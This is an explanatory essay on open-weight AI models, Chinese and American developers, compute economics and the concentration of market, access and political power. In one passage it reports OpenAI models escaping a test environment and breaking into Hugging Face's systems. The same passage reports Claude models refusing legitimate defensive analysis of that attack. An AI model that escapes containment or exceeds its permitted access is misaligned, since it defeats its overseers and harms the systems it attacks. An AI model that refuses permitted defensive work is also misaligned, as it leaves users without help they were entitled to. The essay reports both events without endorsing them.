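# Open-Weight Models, Developers Outside the United States, and the Concentration of Power in AI

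## What open-weight models are and what concentration means

Concentration of power in artificial intelligence (AI) is the prospect that a few companies, governments or individuals will control the most capable AI systems and gain influence over everyone who depends on them. People who worry about it usually have a few American companies in mind, especially OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. It has become a practical question whether the concern would disappear if the leading companies were not American, or if anyone could download their models. Chinese companies such as Moonshot AI now publish models that score close to the best American ones, and Meta and Amazon also published large models in the last quarter of 2026.

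The answers depend on what a person actually gets with a download, and on which of several things "concentration" refers to.

### From closed service to open source

A language model starts out as a very large set of numbers with no useful pattern. In training, the developer (the organisation that builds the model) runs enormous amounts of text through it, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers a little at a time until the model predicts the text well. Later rounds of training teach it to answer questions, write code or use other software. The finished numbers are called weights, or parameters. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines them as the values that let a model map an input to an output. Running the finished model to get an answer is called inference. Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips and the data centres that hold them, and inference needs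 it for as long as anyone uses the model.

A model's weights are a huge file, with about 2.8 trillion parameters in the case of Moonshot's current flagship. To run the model, a person needs only this file and enough compute. Without the file, they have to go through someone who has it.

The developer of a closed model keeps the file containing its weights. Customers of Claude Fable 5.2, for example, send text to Anthropic's service and get text back. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $40 per million of output, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026). It can alter the model, raise the price or close an account. On 3 December 2026, Fable 5.2 had the highest score of any publicly available model, 368, on an index built to put models from different years on one scale (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight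 Models?*, 2026). Developers also keep some closed models entirely to themselves, so the frontier, meaning the most capable models in existence, may be ahead of every publicly ranked model. Raschka acknowledges that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier in private.

The highest-scoring open-weight model on the same day was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. The lag is the time an open-weight model takes to reach a level a closed model has already reached. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights are on Hugging Face, a website where developers post models, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) describes them as available for independent deployment. A company can install the model on its own machines, adapt it to its own documents and keep it running regardless of what Moonshot does later.

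Moonshot has nonetheless kept some control. Its licence requires any company that sells the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year to first sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Meta's licence for its own open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, has a similar $20 million threshold, according to Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media*. The term "open-weight" also covers models with no revenue ceiling, such as those from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, whose permissive licences let anyone host and resell them.

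People who download a model also get the results of its developer's training decisions. In *Will Open Source AI Shift Power from ‘Big Tech’?*, Slater and Masiello (2023) contrast this with ordinary open-source software, where a programmer can rewrite any line. Someone who builds on a base model, the pretrained model underneath another developer's product, inherits whatever went into the pretraining. For example, Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. By its own account, the released version solves 81% of the problems on one cybersecurity test, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. A well-equipped user might train some of that ability back in, but most users will have the model as Moonshot released it.

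The developer of a fully open-source model publishes the training data and code along with the weights, so that others can check how the model was made and, with enough compute, rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of a Swiss public consortium that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released all three. Such releases are rare. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information that the standard definition of open source requires. People also use the term "open source" loosely. GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026) clearly explains the difference between open-weight and open-source models, but a photo caption in the same article calls Kimi K3 the world's largest open-source model.

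### Developer, host and government

The host is the organisation that runs a model on its computers for others. The developer of a closed model either hosts it or chooses who does. Publishing the weights separates the roles of developer and host. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models that had escaped a test environment broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face wanted AI help to work out how. Anthropic's Claude models refused much of the job because their safeguards did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one. According to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), Hugging Face then turned to a version of GLM-5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, that the American chipmaker Nvidia had compressed. Z.ai did not have to approve this use or even know about it.

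The developer of a model, the company hosting it and the host's parent company can each be in a different country. For example, the Irish subsidiary of an American cloud company might offer GLM-5.2 to customers from a data centre in Dublin. The developer, Z.ai, is in China and the host is in Ireland, but the US government may be the most likely to end the service, because it has legal authority over the parent company. In July 2026, GZERO Media reported, the White House was considering putting Chinese AI laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have barred Americans from using their models without a licence. By September, according to Mozilla, the US government had debated a ban and decided against it. The Chinese government could forbid Z.ai to publish its next model, but it could not recall the copy in Dublin because, as CSET points out, nobody can close a model again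 after its release.

That week, Hugging Face had provider independence, the ability to keep working when any one developer, host or government withdraws access. This differs from diffusion, which is the spread of capable models across countries, firms and users. If every office in a country uses the same foreign chatbot, diffusion is high, but the country has no provider independence.

### Three kinds of concentration

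Market concentration means that a few firms hold most of the sales or use of a product. It can exist even when nobody controls access to the product. Slater and Masiello give the example of web browsers. Firefox is open source and free, yet a few companies' browsers dominate use. Anyone who dislikes the leading browser can replace it in a few minutes, but most people don't. Slater and Masiello's other example, the Android phone system, is less clear-cut because the code is open but Google keeps a large say over its development.

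Each country's share of the AI market depends on what is counted. Chinese laboratories produced 73% of the tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, in the latest week tracked as of 3 December, and American laboratories produced 19%, while American models had 81% of the app download market in the third quarter. These figures come from UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026), which relays reporting by CNBC. They group firms by country, so they don't show how few firms hold each share.

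Access control is the power of a company or government to decide who may use a model and to end that use. It does not require a large market share. A start-up with a closed model and a hundred customers has complete control over access to that model, even if it has no influence in the industry. The clearest example among the large developers is Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 without the strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Anthropic supplies Mythos only to organisations it has approved, and would still have this power if its sales halved. A government can have it without selling anything. Gangwar (2026) mentions in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that government directives had earlier taken Fable and Mythos models off the market.

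Political concentration is the most serious of the three and has the least to do with sales. It means that a small group gains power over a state or society that others can no longer check. For example, a president could download open-weight models from four competing developers, install them in state data centres, and use them to read citizens' messages and do the work of officials who had refused to carry out his orders. The market for models would still be competitive, and his opponents could download the same files. But he would have escaped a check on his power because he would no longer need those officials. Provider independence, which protected Hugging Face, would protect him too, since no developer could cut him off.

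Public arguments tend to mix the three kinds of concentration. In July 2026, more than twenty companies, including Microsoft and Nvidia, wrote to the Trump administration against restricting open-weight models. In one sentence, they warned of both "a small number of single points of failure", which concerns control of access, and weaker competition, which concerns markets. Brookings argues that dominance by a few closed providers would produce an "overconcentration of power", and names regulatory capture, where companies shape the rules meant to bind them, as one result. Market share would then bring political influence, though capturing a regulator is far short of having power that nobody can check. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued that advanced AI should not be concentrated among a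 small number of companies. This could be a claim about markets or about access, and evidence for one of these claims would not establish the other.

### The leading developers in late 2026

The best-known developers divide roughly by country, with closed flagships mostly American and open-weight ones mostly Chinese.

| Developer | Country | Release practice | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | Closed flagship | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |
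| Anthropic | United States | Closed | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Mythos 5.2 |
| Google | United States | Closed flagship | Gemini 4 Argon |
| Meta | United States | Both | Muse Spark Open (open-weight), Muse Wonder (closed) |
| xAI | United States | Closed flagship | Grok series |
| Moonshot AI | China | Open-weight, with conditions for large hosts | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Alibaba | China | Open-weight for at least part of its range | Qwen3.8-27B |
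| DeepSeek | China | Open-weight, permissive licence | DeepSeek series |
| Z.ai | China | Open-weight | GLM-5.2 |
| Xiaomi | China | Open-weight | MiMo series |
| Mistral | France | Open-weight for at least part of its range | Clipstral (a small search model) |

The pattern has exceptions. Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October and announced it in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Within seven weeks, Amazon's Ergo had become the highest-scoring American open-weight model in Raschka's comparison. Meta keeps a more advanced system, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026). OpenAI sells its newest models through ChatGPT Work, its coding product Codex and an interface for other companies' software, according to its *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra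 and Sol*. But it has also published the weights of smaller models in the gpt-oss family, as Google has with its Gemma family. Mistral's Clipstral, which AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* lists at 1.24 billion parameters, is far too small to compete with any company's flagship model.

### A test for each concern

Country and release practice often go together, so an objection to "Chinese models" may really be about downloadable models, and an objection to "American AI companies" may really be about closed services. Readers can test a stated concern by imagining a change in only the company, the country or the release practice, and checking whether the concern remains.

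The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro came close to being a real-life version of this test. Moonshot first offered the model on 23 October through its own apps and programming interface, and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. The model was in practice closed for twelve days, until Moonshot released the weights. The company and country behind it stayed the same. Customers who feared that Moonshot might cut off service then had much less to fear, provided they had the machines to run the model or could find another host. The release did nothing for customers who distrusted Moonshot's choices in training. It also gave anyone worried about misuse more reason to worry, because, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued in July, a developer can't revoke access to weights it has already released.

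If Anthropic were a French company with the same rules for Mythos, an applicant in Brazil would still depend on its approval. But the French government, rather than the US government, would be able to order a suspension. That would matter a great deal to a French ministry and perhaps very little to the Brazilian applicant, so whether a concern remains can depend on whose concern it is. If OpenAI took Anthropic's place instead, the US government would keep its authority over the model.

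Real cases are rarely this simple. American export controls have limited Chinese developers' supply of advanced chips, and GZERO Media lists this as one reason they publish their weights, so a developer's country partly determines whether it does so. The developers also may not be independent of one another. In July the Trump administration accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which means training its own model on their outputs. Moonshot denied it, and several researchers doubted that this was technically plausible. If the accusation were true, Kimi would be weaker without the closed American models to which it seems to offer an alternative.

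## The case that open weights disperse power, and the reply that power follows compute

When commercial closed models refused to help Hugging Face analyse the attack on its systems, Hugging Face used a downloaded model instead. Supporters of open-weight models expect the same to hold across the economy, arguing that if enough people can run capable models themselves, no company will be able to dictate to them. Critics agree that downloading a model frees users from its developer, but they expect the companies that own the chips to be able to dictate to users instead.

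### The dispersal case

The supporters' argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer cannot recall a model's weights after releasing them.
2. Anyone with enough chips can host the model, so hosts have to compete on price.
3. Users can inspect the model, adapt it and keep the same version for as long as they like.
4. Therefore, no single firm can set the terms on which everyone else uses AI.

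All three premises appear in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the open letter of 24 July against restrictions on open-weight models. Nvidia's copy of the first version lists 25 companies and groups as signatories, and more than 270 had signed by 3 August.

The signatories present the first premise as a risk. They concede that the original developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But for a user who fears being cut off, the developer's loss of control is the main attraction. The security researcher Niels Provos made that case in a June essay summarised by Noqta (2026). His example was Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just switched off worldwide after a US government order. No order could have switched off copies already on users' own machines.

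A model's developer can also impose terms on users without cutting off their access. In *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays*, Andrew Ng (2026), who once led the Google Brain research team, objects to Anthropic's restriction on using Fable 5 to build competing language models. At first, Anthropic weakened the model's answers to people it detected doing such research, without telling them. After protests, it agreed to be open about the practice but kept the restriction. Ng compares this to Microsoft forbidding customers to write rival software with its tools. Anthropic justified the rule on safety grounds, which Ng did not find convincing. His objection would stand even if Anthropic were right about safety, because he thinks it is risky to build on a platform whose owner can change the rules overnight.

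The second premise is that open weights make it easier for users to escape a price increase. Suppose a hospital uses a DeepSeek model through a host that then doubles its price. The hospital can move to another host running the same weights, and its staff may not notice the change. If the hospital used Claude and Anthropic doubled the price, it would have to switch to a different model and test everything again to avoid the increase. The premise is weaker for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because Moonshot's licence gives the company some control over large hosts.

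Under the third premise, the hospital could also keep a version it had tested and found reliable, even after the developer had moved on to newer ones. The letter's signatories add that customers can keep control of their data and whatever they have built around a model.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, cares more about what people read and believe than about prices. In a speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he predicted that people would soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants. Every assistant has biases, he said, so societies need a variety of assistants for the same reason they need a varied press. Most countries cannot afford to train a large model from scratch, but they could adapt an open one to their own languages and values.

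The investors Gavin Baker and David Sacks go further and treat dispersal as the answer to the dangers of AI itself. According to TechFeed's summary, Baker argues that there are only two options for a dangerous technology, which are to entrust it to a few companies and politicians or to spread it as widely as possible. He prefers the second because people with absolute power have rarely used it well. Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser and now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called frontier AI "too powerful to centralize". But there are options in between. In *taxi driver*, mtslive points out that the United States treats firearms as too dangerous either to centralise or to distribute without limits.

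Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion follows only for models that developers have already released. Meta published Muse Spark Open but kept the more advanced Muse Wonder to itself, and competition among hosts of Muse Spark Open will not lower the price of Muse Wonder. The premises also don't address who supplies the hosts with chips.

### The reply from compute

The best-known version of the reply came from a quarrel on social media in August 2026. On the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, Baker said several people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, called this "completely false", according to Benzinga, and Baker thanked him for setting the record straight. Sacks said Amodei himself had not directly addressed the claim, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David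 Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* Baker's wider complaint is that Anthropic wants a world in which it and the US government decide who may use the most powerful AI. That complaint does not depend on the claim about Amodei, which is poor evidence because it is second-hand and its sources are unnamed.

Amodei answered on 15 August. He rejected Baker's two options as a "false choice" and wrote that AI tends to concentrate power for reasons that have little to do with regulation and more to do with scaling laws. Scaling laws are the regularities researchers have found between the size of a training run and the quality of the resulting model. More compute and data produce a better model fairly predictably, so whoever can pay for the largest run can expect to have the best model. Amodei thought open weights help "some", but "they simply shift the concentration somewhat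 to those with the most compute and chips". He identified these as roughly the frontier laboratories, plus perhaps the hardware providers.

Amodei wrote that open models help somewhat and shift the concentration of power somewhat. A later headline in The Decoder, relayed by TechFeed, made the stronger claim that they "just" shift power to whoever owns the chips.

Chips could give a company power in two ways, which Amodei's post does not separate. Training the next model requires them, so a company with few chips can use today's open-weight model but cannot make its successor. Chips also determine how much work a company can get out of a model it already has. If a law firm can run ten copies of Kimi at once and a bank can run 100,000, the bank can do about 10,000 times as much work in the same time, even though both downloaded the same file.

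*Open (For Business)* (Widder, Whittaker and West, 2023) made a similar argument three years earlier, from a very different position. Meredith Whittaker runs the foundation behind the messaging service Signal, and Sarah Myers West works at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. They argue that a developer can publish a large AI system's code, data, documentation and weights, but can't give away the computing infrastructure needed to build and operate it. Even the few non-corporate groups that published everything usually had to rent their machines from large technology companies. They conclude that openness is necessary but not sufficient for a level playing field.

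Widder and colleagues also argue, as Amodei does not, that large companies can use openness to strengthen their position. A company that gives away a popular tool sets the standard others build on, and outside programmers improve the tool for free. Widder and colleagues say they wrote the paper because many of the loudest calls to exempt open-source AI from regulation came from the companies that open-source AI was supposed to threaten. They agree with Amodei about compute but propose a different remedy. They want checks on the large technology companies, while Amodei, who runs a frontier laboratory, wants a set of rules that his company has helped to design.

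In 2023, *Open (For Business)* said that only a few large technology corporations could create and deploy large AI systems from start to finish. That claim is now dated, because more organisations can train a strong model, including Moonshot, which was not one of those corporations. All of them still need a great many chips.

The precedent that supporters cite most often is Linux, the free operating system. LeCun recalled that in the late 1990s, anyone starting a website bought proprietary machines and software from companies such as Sun Microsystems. Within a few years, ordinary hardware running open-source software had replaced these products, and he expects the same to happen in AI. He is right about the operating system, but websites then moved onto rented servers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft dominate that market, according to *Competition, Innovation, and Research* by the National Telecommunications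 and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency. So the operating system became free while the market for the servers it runs on became more concentrated, which is close to what Amodei predicts for AI.

### Why few companies train and many can host

Both sides rely on the same piece of economics. The average cost of supplying a model's output is the cost of training divided by the amount sold, plus the cost of running the model for each unit:

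average cost = (training cost ÷ units sold) + running cost per unit

The developer pays the training cost once, however many people use the model. NTIA compares AI models to television programmes and books because all three are expensive to make and cheap to copy.

Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose training a model costs $1 billion, which is modest by current standards, and running it costs $2 per million tokens. Customers want a billion of these million-token units a year, and the model is worth selling for one year. A host that downloads the weights pays nothing for training but spends $10 million on engineers and setup.

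| Supplier | Fixed cost | Units sold | Fixed cost per unit | Running cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only developer | $1 billion | 1 billion | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| One of five equal developers | $1 billion | 200 million | $5 | $2 | $7 |
| One of 100 equal hosts | $10 million | 10 million | $1 | $2 | $3 |

A developer that has the whole market can charge $4 and make a profit, while five equal developers would each lose money at that price, which favours having few developers. But a host with 1% of the market has the same unit costs as a developer with all of it, so there is room for a hundred hosts. One released model could therefore support a very competitive hosting market, as the supporters say, even if hardly anyone can afford to train its successor.

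How many developers survive depends on how fast training costs grow relative to demand. If customers wanted ten times as much and training still cost $1 billion, five equal developers would have average costs of $2.50, against $2.10 for a single developer, and competition would be possible. If the training cost also rose tenfold, the figures would go back to $7 and $3. Amodei's case depends on the second pattern, where companies keep spending more on training because a bigger run gives a better model. In August 2025, Sacks was impressed by how many competitors remained. He counted five major American companies at the frontier and called the situation "Goldilocks", according to Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025). Five companies are enough to prevent a monopoly, but that is still a small number.

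The same figures leave it unclear who will pay for training, which is a problem for the dispersal case. Suppose a developer releases its weights and keeps a tenth of the market. Competition from hosts holds the price near $3, so the developer earns $1 above running costs on each of 100 million units, or $100 million a year towards a training bill of $1 billion. It has to find the rest elsewhere, perhaps from selling other products, from a government or from licence fees. This shortfall may be why Moonshot and Meta both set special terms for large hosts.

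Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, thinks the debate neglects this problem. Volunteers can write open-source software in their spare time, but they cannot donate the electricity and hardware for a training run. If the accusations of distillation are true, he adds, the closed laboratories have been covering some of the open developers' costs.

Supporters have proposals for sharing the cost. LeCun helped start Project Tapestry, in which institutions around the world would train a model together. Each would train on its own data with its own machines and share only the resulting parameters, not the data. In one example, fifty equal partners would pay $20 million each. Participants from Europe, Asia and the Gulf attended a first workshop in Paris in May. LeCun admits that getting everybody to work together is hard. Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is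 a risk, not a solution*, wants public and philanthropic money to fund a research commons. He accepts that training a frontier model costs billions of dollars and that even a well-funded commons would not match the largest private budgets. He hopes that researchers with less compute will find methods that the large laboratories overlook.

Finally, competition between hosts does little to limit what chip owners charge them. Suppose $1.50 of the $2 running cost is rent for chips. If a few owners control the supply and double the rent, the average cost rises from $3 to $4.50 for all hundred hosts, and customers pay the increase whichever host they choose. If many owners compete, however, none of them can raise the rent alone, and Amodei's argument is much weaker.

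### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks replies to Amodei that regulation would concentrate power more than the technology does. He has made this argument against Anthropic since at least October 2025, when he accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). In March 2026, he said that Anthropic wanted companies to need Washington's permission to release new models or sell AI chips anywhere in the world (quoted in MRC Free Speech America, 2026).

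Sacks set out the charge at greater length on 17 August, in a nine-point answer to Amodei. According to Gao (高, 2026), in *分散还是集中？* ("Disperse or concentrate?"), Sacks complained that Amodei had attacked a straw man, since the critics had never opposed all regulation. He relied on the economist George Stigler's account of regulatory capture, in which an industry tends to get the rules it wants because it has a lot at stake and plenty of money to spend, while the public's interest is spread thinly over millions of unorganised people. Sacks said that Anthropic understood this well, having hired several senior AI officials from the Biden administration and built a network of sympathetic organisations. He dismissed a testing agency as "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences and are known for long queues. He also warned that China would not impose the same delays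 on its own companies.

The cost formula shows how rules could have this effect even if nobody intended it. Suppose every new model had to pass tests costing $20 million. The same rule would add 2 cents per unit for a developer that sells a billion units and $2 per unit for one that sells ten million.

Amodei replied that rules can exempt small developers, and that the ones Anthropic has favoured do. By his account, California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI that Anthropic supported, exempts companies below $500 million. Anthropic objected to the lower threshold in an earlier Californian bill, SB 1047. Amodei also wants stricter tests for frontier models than for weaker ones, and he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a July letter from more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asking the US government to support international work on ways to slow the most advanced development. Anthropic's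 preferred version of a slowdown would apply only to the leading developers, not to those catching up. Amodei argued more generally that fair institutions can spread power instead of concentrating it, as courts protect vulnerable people better than mob justice does.

The exemptions would protect a start-up with a small model, but they would do less for the open-weight developers that matter most for dispersing power. A model has to come close to the frontier before it can draw customers away from Anthropic, and by then its developer is unlikely to be small. In the same post, Amodei endorsed testing open-weight models as they get closer to the frontier. He may have good safety reasons for this, but any delay would affect the releases that put the most pressure on his company's prices. However, Anthropic's own models would have to pass the strictest tests, which suggests that holding back competitors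 is not the only aim.

Comparisons with other industries are inconclusive. Kahn points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety and labour rules, though he grants that big chains find the rules easier to follow. But a restaurant is cheap to open, and safety rules are a small obstacle next to a training bill of billions of dollars. mtslive cites New York taxis, where the industry captured its regulator so thoroughly that the right to drive one became something like an inherited title. Amodei acknowledges in *The Adolescence of Technology* that regulations commonly backfire, and writes that they should impose the least burden necessary. The disagreement is then about particular rules and who will write them, and SB 53 shows only that lawmakers can include an exemption when they choose to.

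### Who gains from each answer

Almost everyone in this debate would profit if others accepted their arguments. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* suggests that how a company makes money helps predict its position.

Chip sellers gain when people run more models, whoever trained them. Shepard (2026) notes that open-weight models could spread AI more widely and so raise the sales of companies like Nvidia. Artzi also sees a defensive benefit for Nvidia, because if training and hosting are divided among many companies, none of them may be strong enough to design its own chips and stop buying Nvidia's. Nvidia would therefore benefit if power were dispersed among its customers, and it is also one of the companies that would hold the power if Amodei is right.

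Cloud companies rent out the computers that run AI models. When Microsoft began offering Meta's open model in 2023, despite its large stake in OpenAI, a spokesperson said that a choice of models would help it remain the leading cloud for AI work, according to a press report cited by NTIA. Microsoft and Amazon signed the July letter, as did Together AI and Fireworks AI, which host other developers' models and need a steady supply of weights.

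Closed laboratories sell access to models that nobody else can run. Axios expects that if open models win, AI will become more like a commodity, reducing the profits of OpenAI and Anthropic as both prepare to go public. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* described OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies with the most to gain from a crackdown. Within days, OpenAI and Google had signed the letter. Both publish smaller open-weight models, and Google also rents out computers, so their interests are mixed. Anthropic did not sign, although Amodei wrote in July that the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models.

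Investors have a stake too. Baker is managing partner of Atreides Management, which signed the letter, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Sacks made much of his fortune investing in technology companies, as Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out. Start-ups that build products on AI models do better when the models are cheap, and so do their shareholders. LeCun's new company is betting that a different kind of AI will overtake language models, so it loses little if language models become free.

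The academics have interests too. Artzi discloses that his research depends on open models and that Google DeepMind also employs him.

According to TechFeed, Baker declared the argument over because nearly every major company except Anthropic had signed the letter. Many of the signatories sell chips, cloud services or hosting. This doesn't show that they are wrong, but their signatures are good evidence that open weights would help their businesses and very little evidence about whether power would end up with the owners of chips, as Amodei claimed. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, distrusts both camps. He expects companies to embed open models throughout the economy while a small circle keeps building the most advanced models and helps write the rules for them.

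### What each side has to show

People who argue that open weights disperse power have to show that open-weight models will stay good enough for customers to leave a closed provider that treats them badly. An open model too outdated for customers to want puts no pressure on closed providers. They also have to show who has a lasting reason to pay for training and then give the model away, since a company that publishes its weights to win customers may stop once it has them. And the companies that host the models must be able to buy chips from enough independent suppliers that no single supplier can dictate terms to all of them.

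Amodei and *Open (For Business)* need evidence that chip owners can refuse service or raise prices without losing business to one another. Showing that chips are expensive and that a few companies own most of them is not enough, because owners who compete to rent out their chips may have large revenues and very little power over their customers. If the chip owners are mostly different companies from the frontier laboratories, open weights would at least divide power between two groups that closed models might have brought together. Amodei also offers regulation as the better remedy, so he has to show that the rules would restrain Anthropic as much as they restrain a company that wants to publish a rival to Claude.

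Both sides could prove largely right. A hundred hosts might sell last year's best model at close to cost, while three or four companies own most of the chips and keep this year's best model to themselves. A hospital that needed a reliable assistant for its paperwork would then have all the independence the July letter promised, but a government that needed the strongest model to defend its networks would still have to ask one of those companies for access.

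## The cases for national control and for limits on release

The supporters of open weights and the critics who point to chips both worry that too few companies will have power over AI. Others consider the number of companies secondary. Amodei cares more about which governments have the strongest models. Officials in Brussels, Ottawa and New Delhi want systems that no foreign company or government can switch off. Some researchers consider certain capabilities so dangerous that they would rather leave them with a few owners than let everyone download them.

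### A lead for the democracies

Amodei ranked his fears in *Our position on open-weights models*, which Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, three days after the open letter against restrictions. He most fears that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to gain permanent military superiority or to repress its own people far more deeply. He considers the Chinese Communist Party the most capable threat of this kind, but not the only one. His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend.

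He wrote that whether a model has open weights is "irrelevant" to the first fear. The most dangerous model might be one that a Chinese laboratory trains in secret and gives only to the army for its drones and to the Ministry of State Security for surveillance. Banning American businesses from using Kimi would not prevent that.

He proposed three measures instead:

1. The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling. China can make only a limited number of such chips itself. Because better models need more compute, Amodei concludes that it cannot overtake the United States without American chips.
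2. It should crack down on industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier but not past it.
3. All sufficiently capable models, open or closed and from any country, should have to pass tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Amodei accepts that the tests must be global to be effective, so they would need the cooperation of the Chinese government, which the chip controls treat as an adversary. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons, which threaten it too.

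His claim that openness is irrelevant holds for Chinese models but not for American ones. If Anthropic published the weights of Mythos 5.2, the Chinese army could have the same model within hours. It might lack the chips to run many copies, but the American lead in model quality would be gone. Anyone who wants the United States to stay ahead therefore has a reason to keep the best American models closed, whatever they think of open Chinese models such as Kimi.

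Amodei measures the lead by whose military has the best model, but openness also matters to people who measure it by whose models the world builds on. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, urges the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority, because it would otherwise cede the global ecosystem to China. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* argues that open models matter to activists living under authoritarian governments, who need tools those governments don't control. Openness may matter a great deal to these activists, even though their use of downloaded models does not change the military balance.

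Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, presented the choice more starkly in the Washington Post in 2024. He wrote that either the United States and its allies spread AI and its benefits or authoritarian governments use it to entrench their power, and that "there is no third option". *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) lists what he wanted from a US-led coalition: better security to protect its lead, many more data centres and power plants, a common policy on exports and foreign investment, and new international norms. He was still making the argument two years later, according to *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch* (Stan, 2026).

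Altman is less convinced than Amodei that chip controls will secure the American lead. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese version of an October interview with Politico, reports that he wants America to lead but rejects controls meant to benefit only Americans. He argued that blocking hardware will not settle the long-term contest because weights can travel over a network. He also said that OpenAI's best unreleased model was far stronger than the best model of any Chinese company. Outsiders can't check this claim, but if it is true, the American lead is larger than public rankings suggest.

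The obvious objection is that this accepts a concentration of power in one country. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. *India's quest for sovereign AI is off to a splendid start*, published in Mint, points out that the order did not distinguish between a bank in Mumbai, a hospital in Nairobi and a university in Berlin. America's allies, who would presumably belong to Altman's coalition, also lost access. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology commissioner, protested that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk" (The Star, 2026, *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'*). Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic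 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

In the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led international forum, modelled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency, so that no single country would dominate AI. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), the forum would set standards and make the technology available to countries and companies that take part and follow the rules. But access would still depend on conditions set by a body that the United States would lead.

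A more modest reply is that American control is dangerous but easier to correct than Chinese control, because American governments face elections and courts. The June order supports this only weakly. Anthropic restored Fable 5 after less than three weeks, but it could do so because the government chose to lift its restriction, without any court or ally forcing it to.

Rivals might also refuse to let one country pull ahead. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state seeking sole dominance in AI should expect other states to sabotage its projects. The paper was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. If they are right, a large enough American lead could provoke conflict even though it was meant to prevent it.

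### Systems that no foreigner can switch off

Many governments outside the United States and China want the third option that Altman ruled out. Canada's government is determined to have infrastructure under Canadian control and Canadian law. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the country must not depend on platforms that can be "restricted or withdrawn at the discretion of a foreign government". Evan Solomon, the AI minister, told a parliamentary committee that he and the prime minister had launched the strategy on 4 June. A day before the launch, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that Europe could not risk depending on others for the technologies that keep its hospitals running and its energy grids stable. Her statement accompanied a package of laws and plans described in the European Commission's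 *Commission proposes tech sovereignty package to strengthen Europe's digital autonomy and resilience* (2026).

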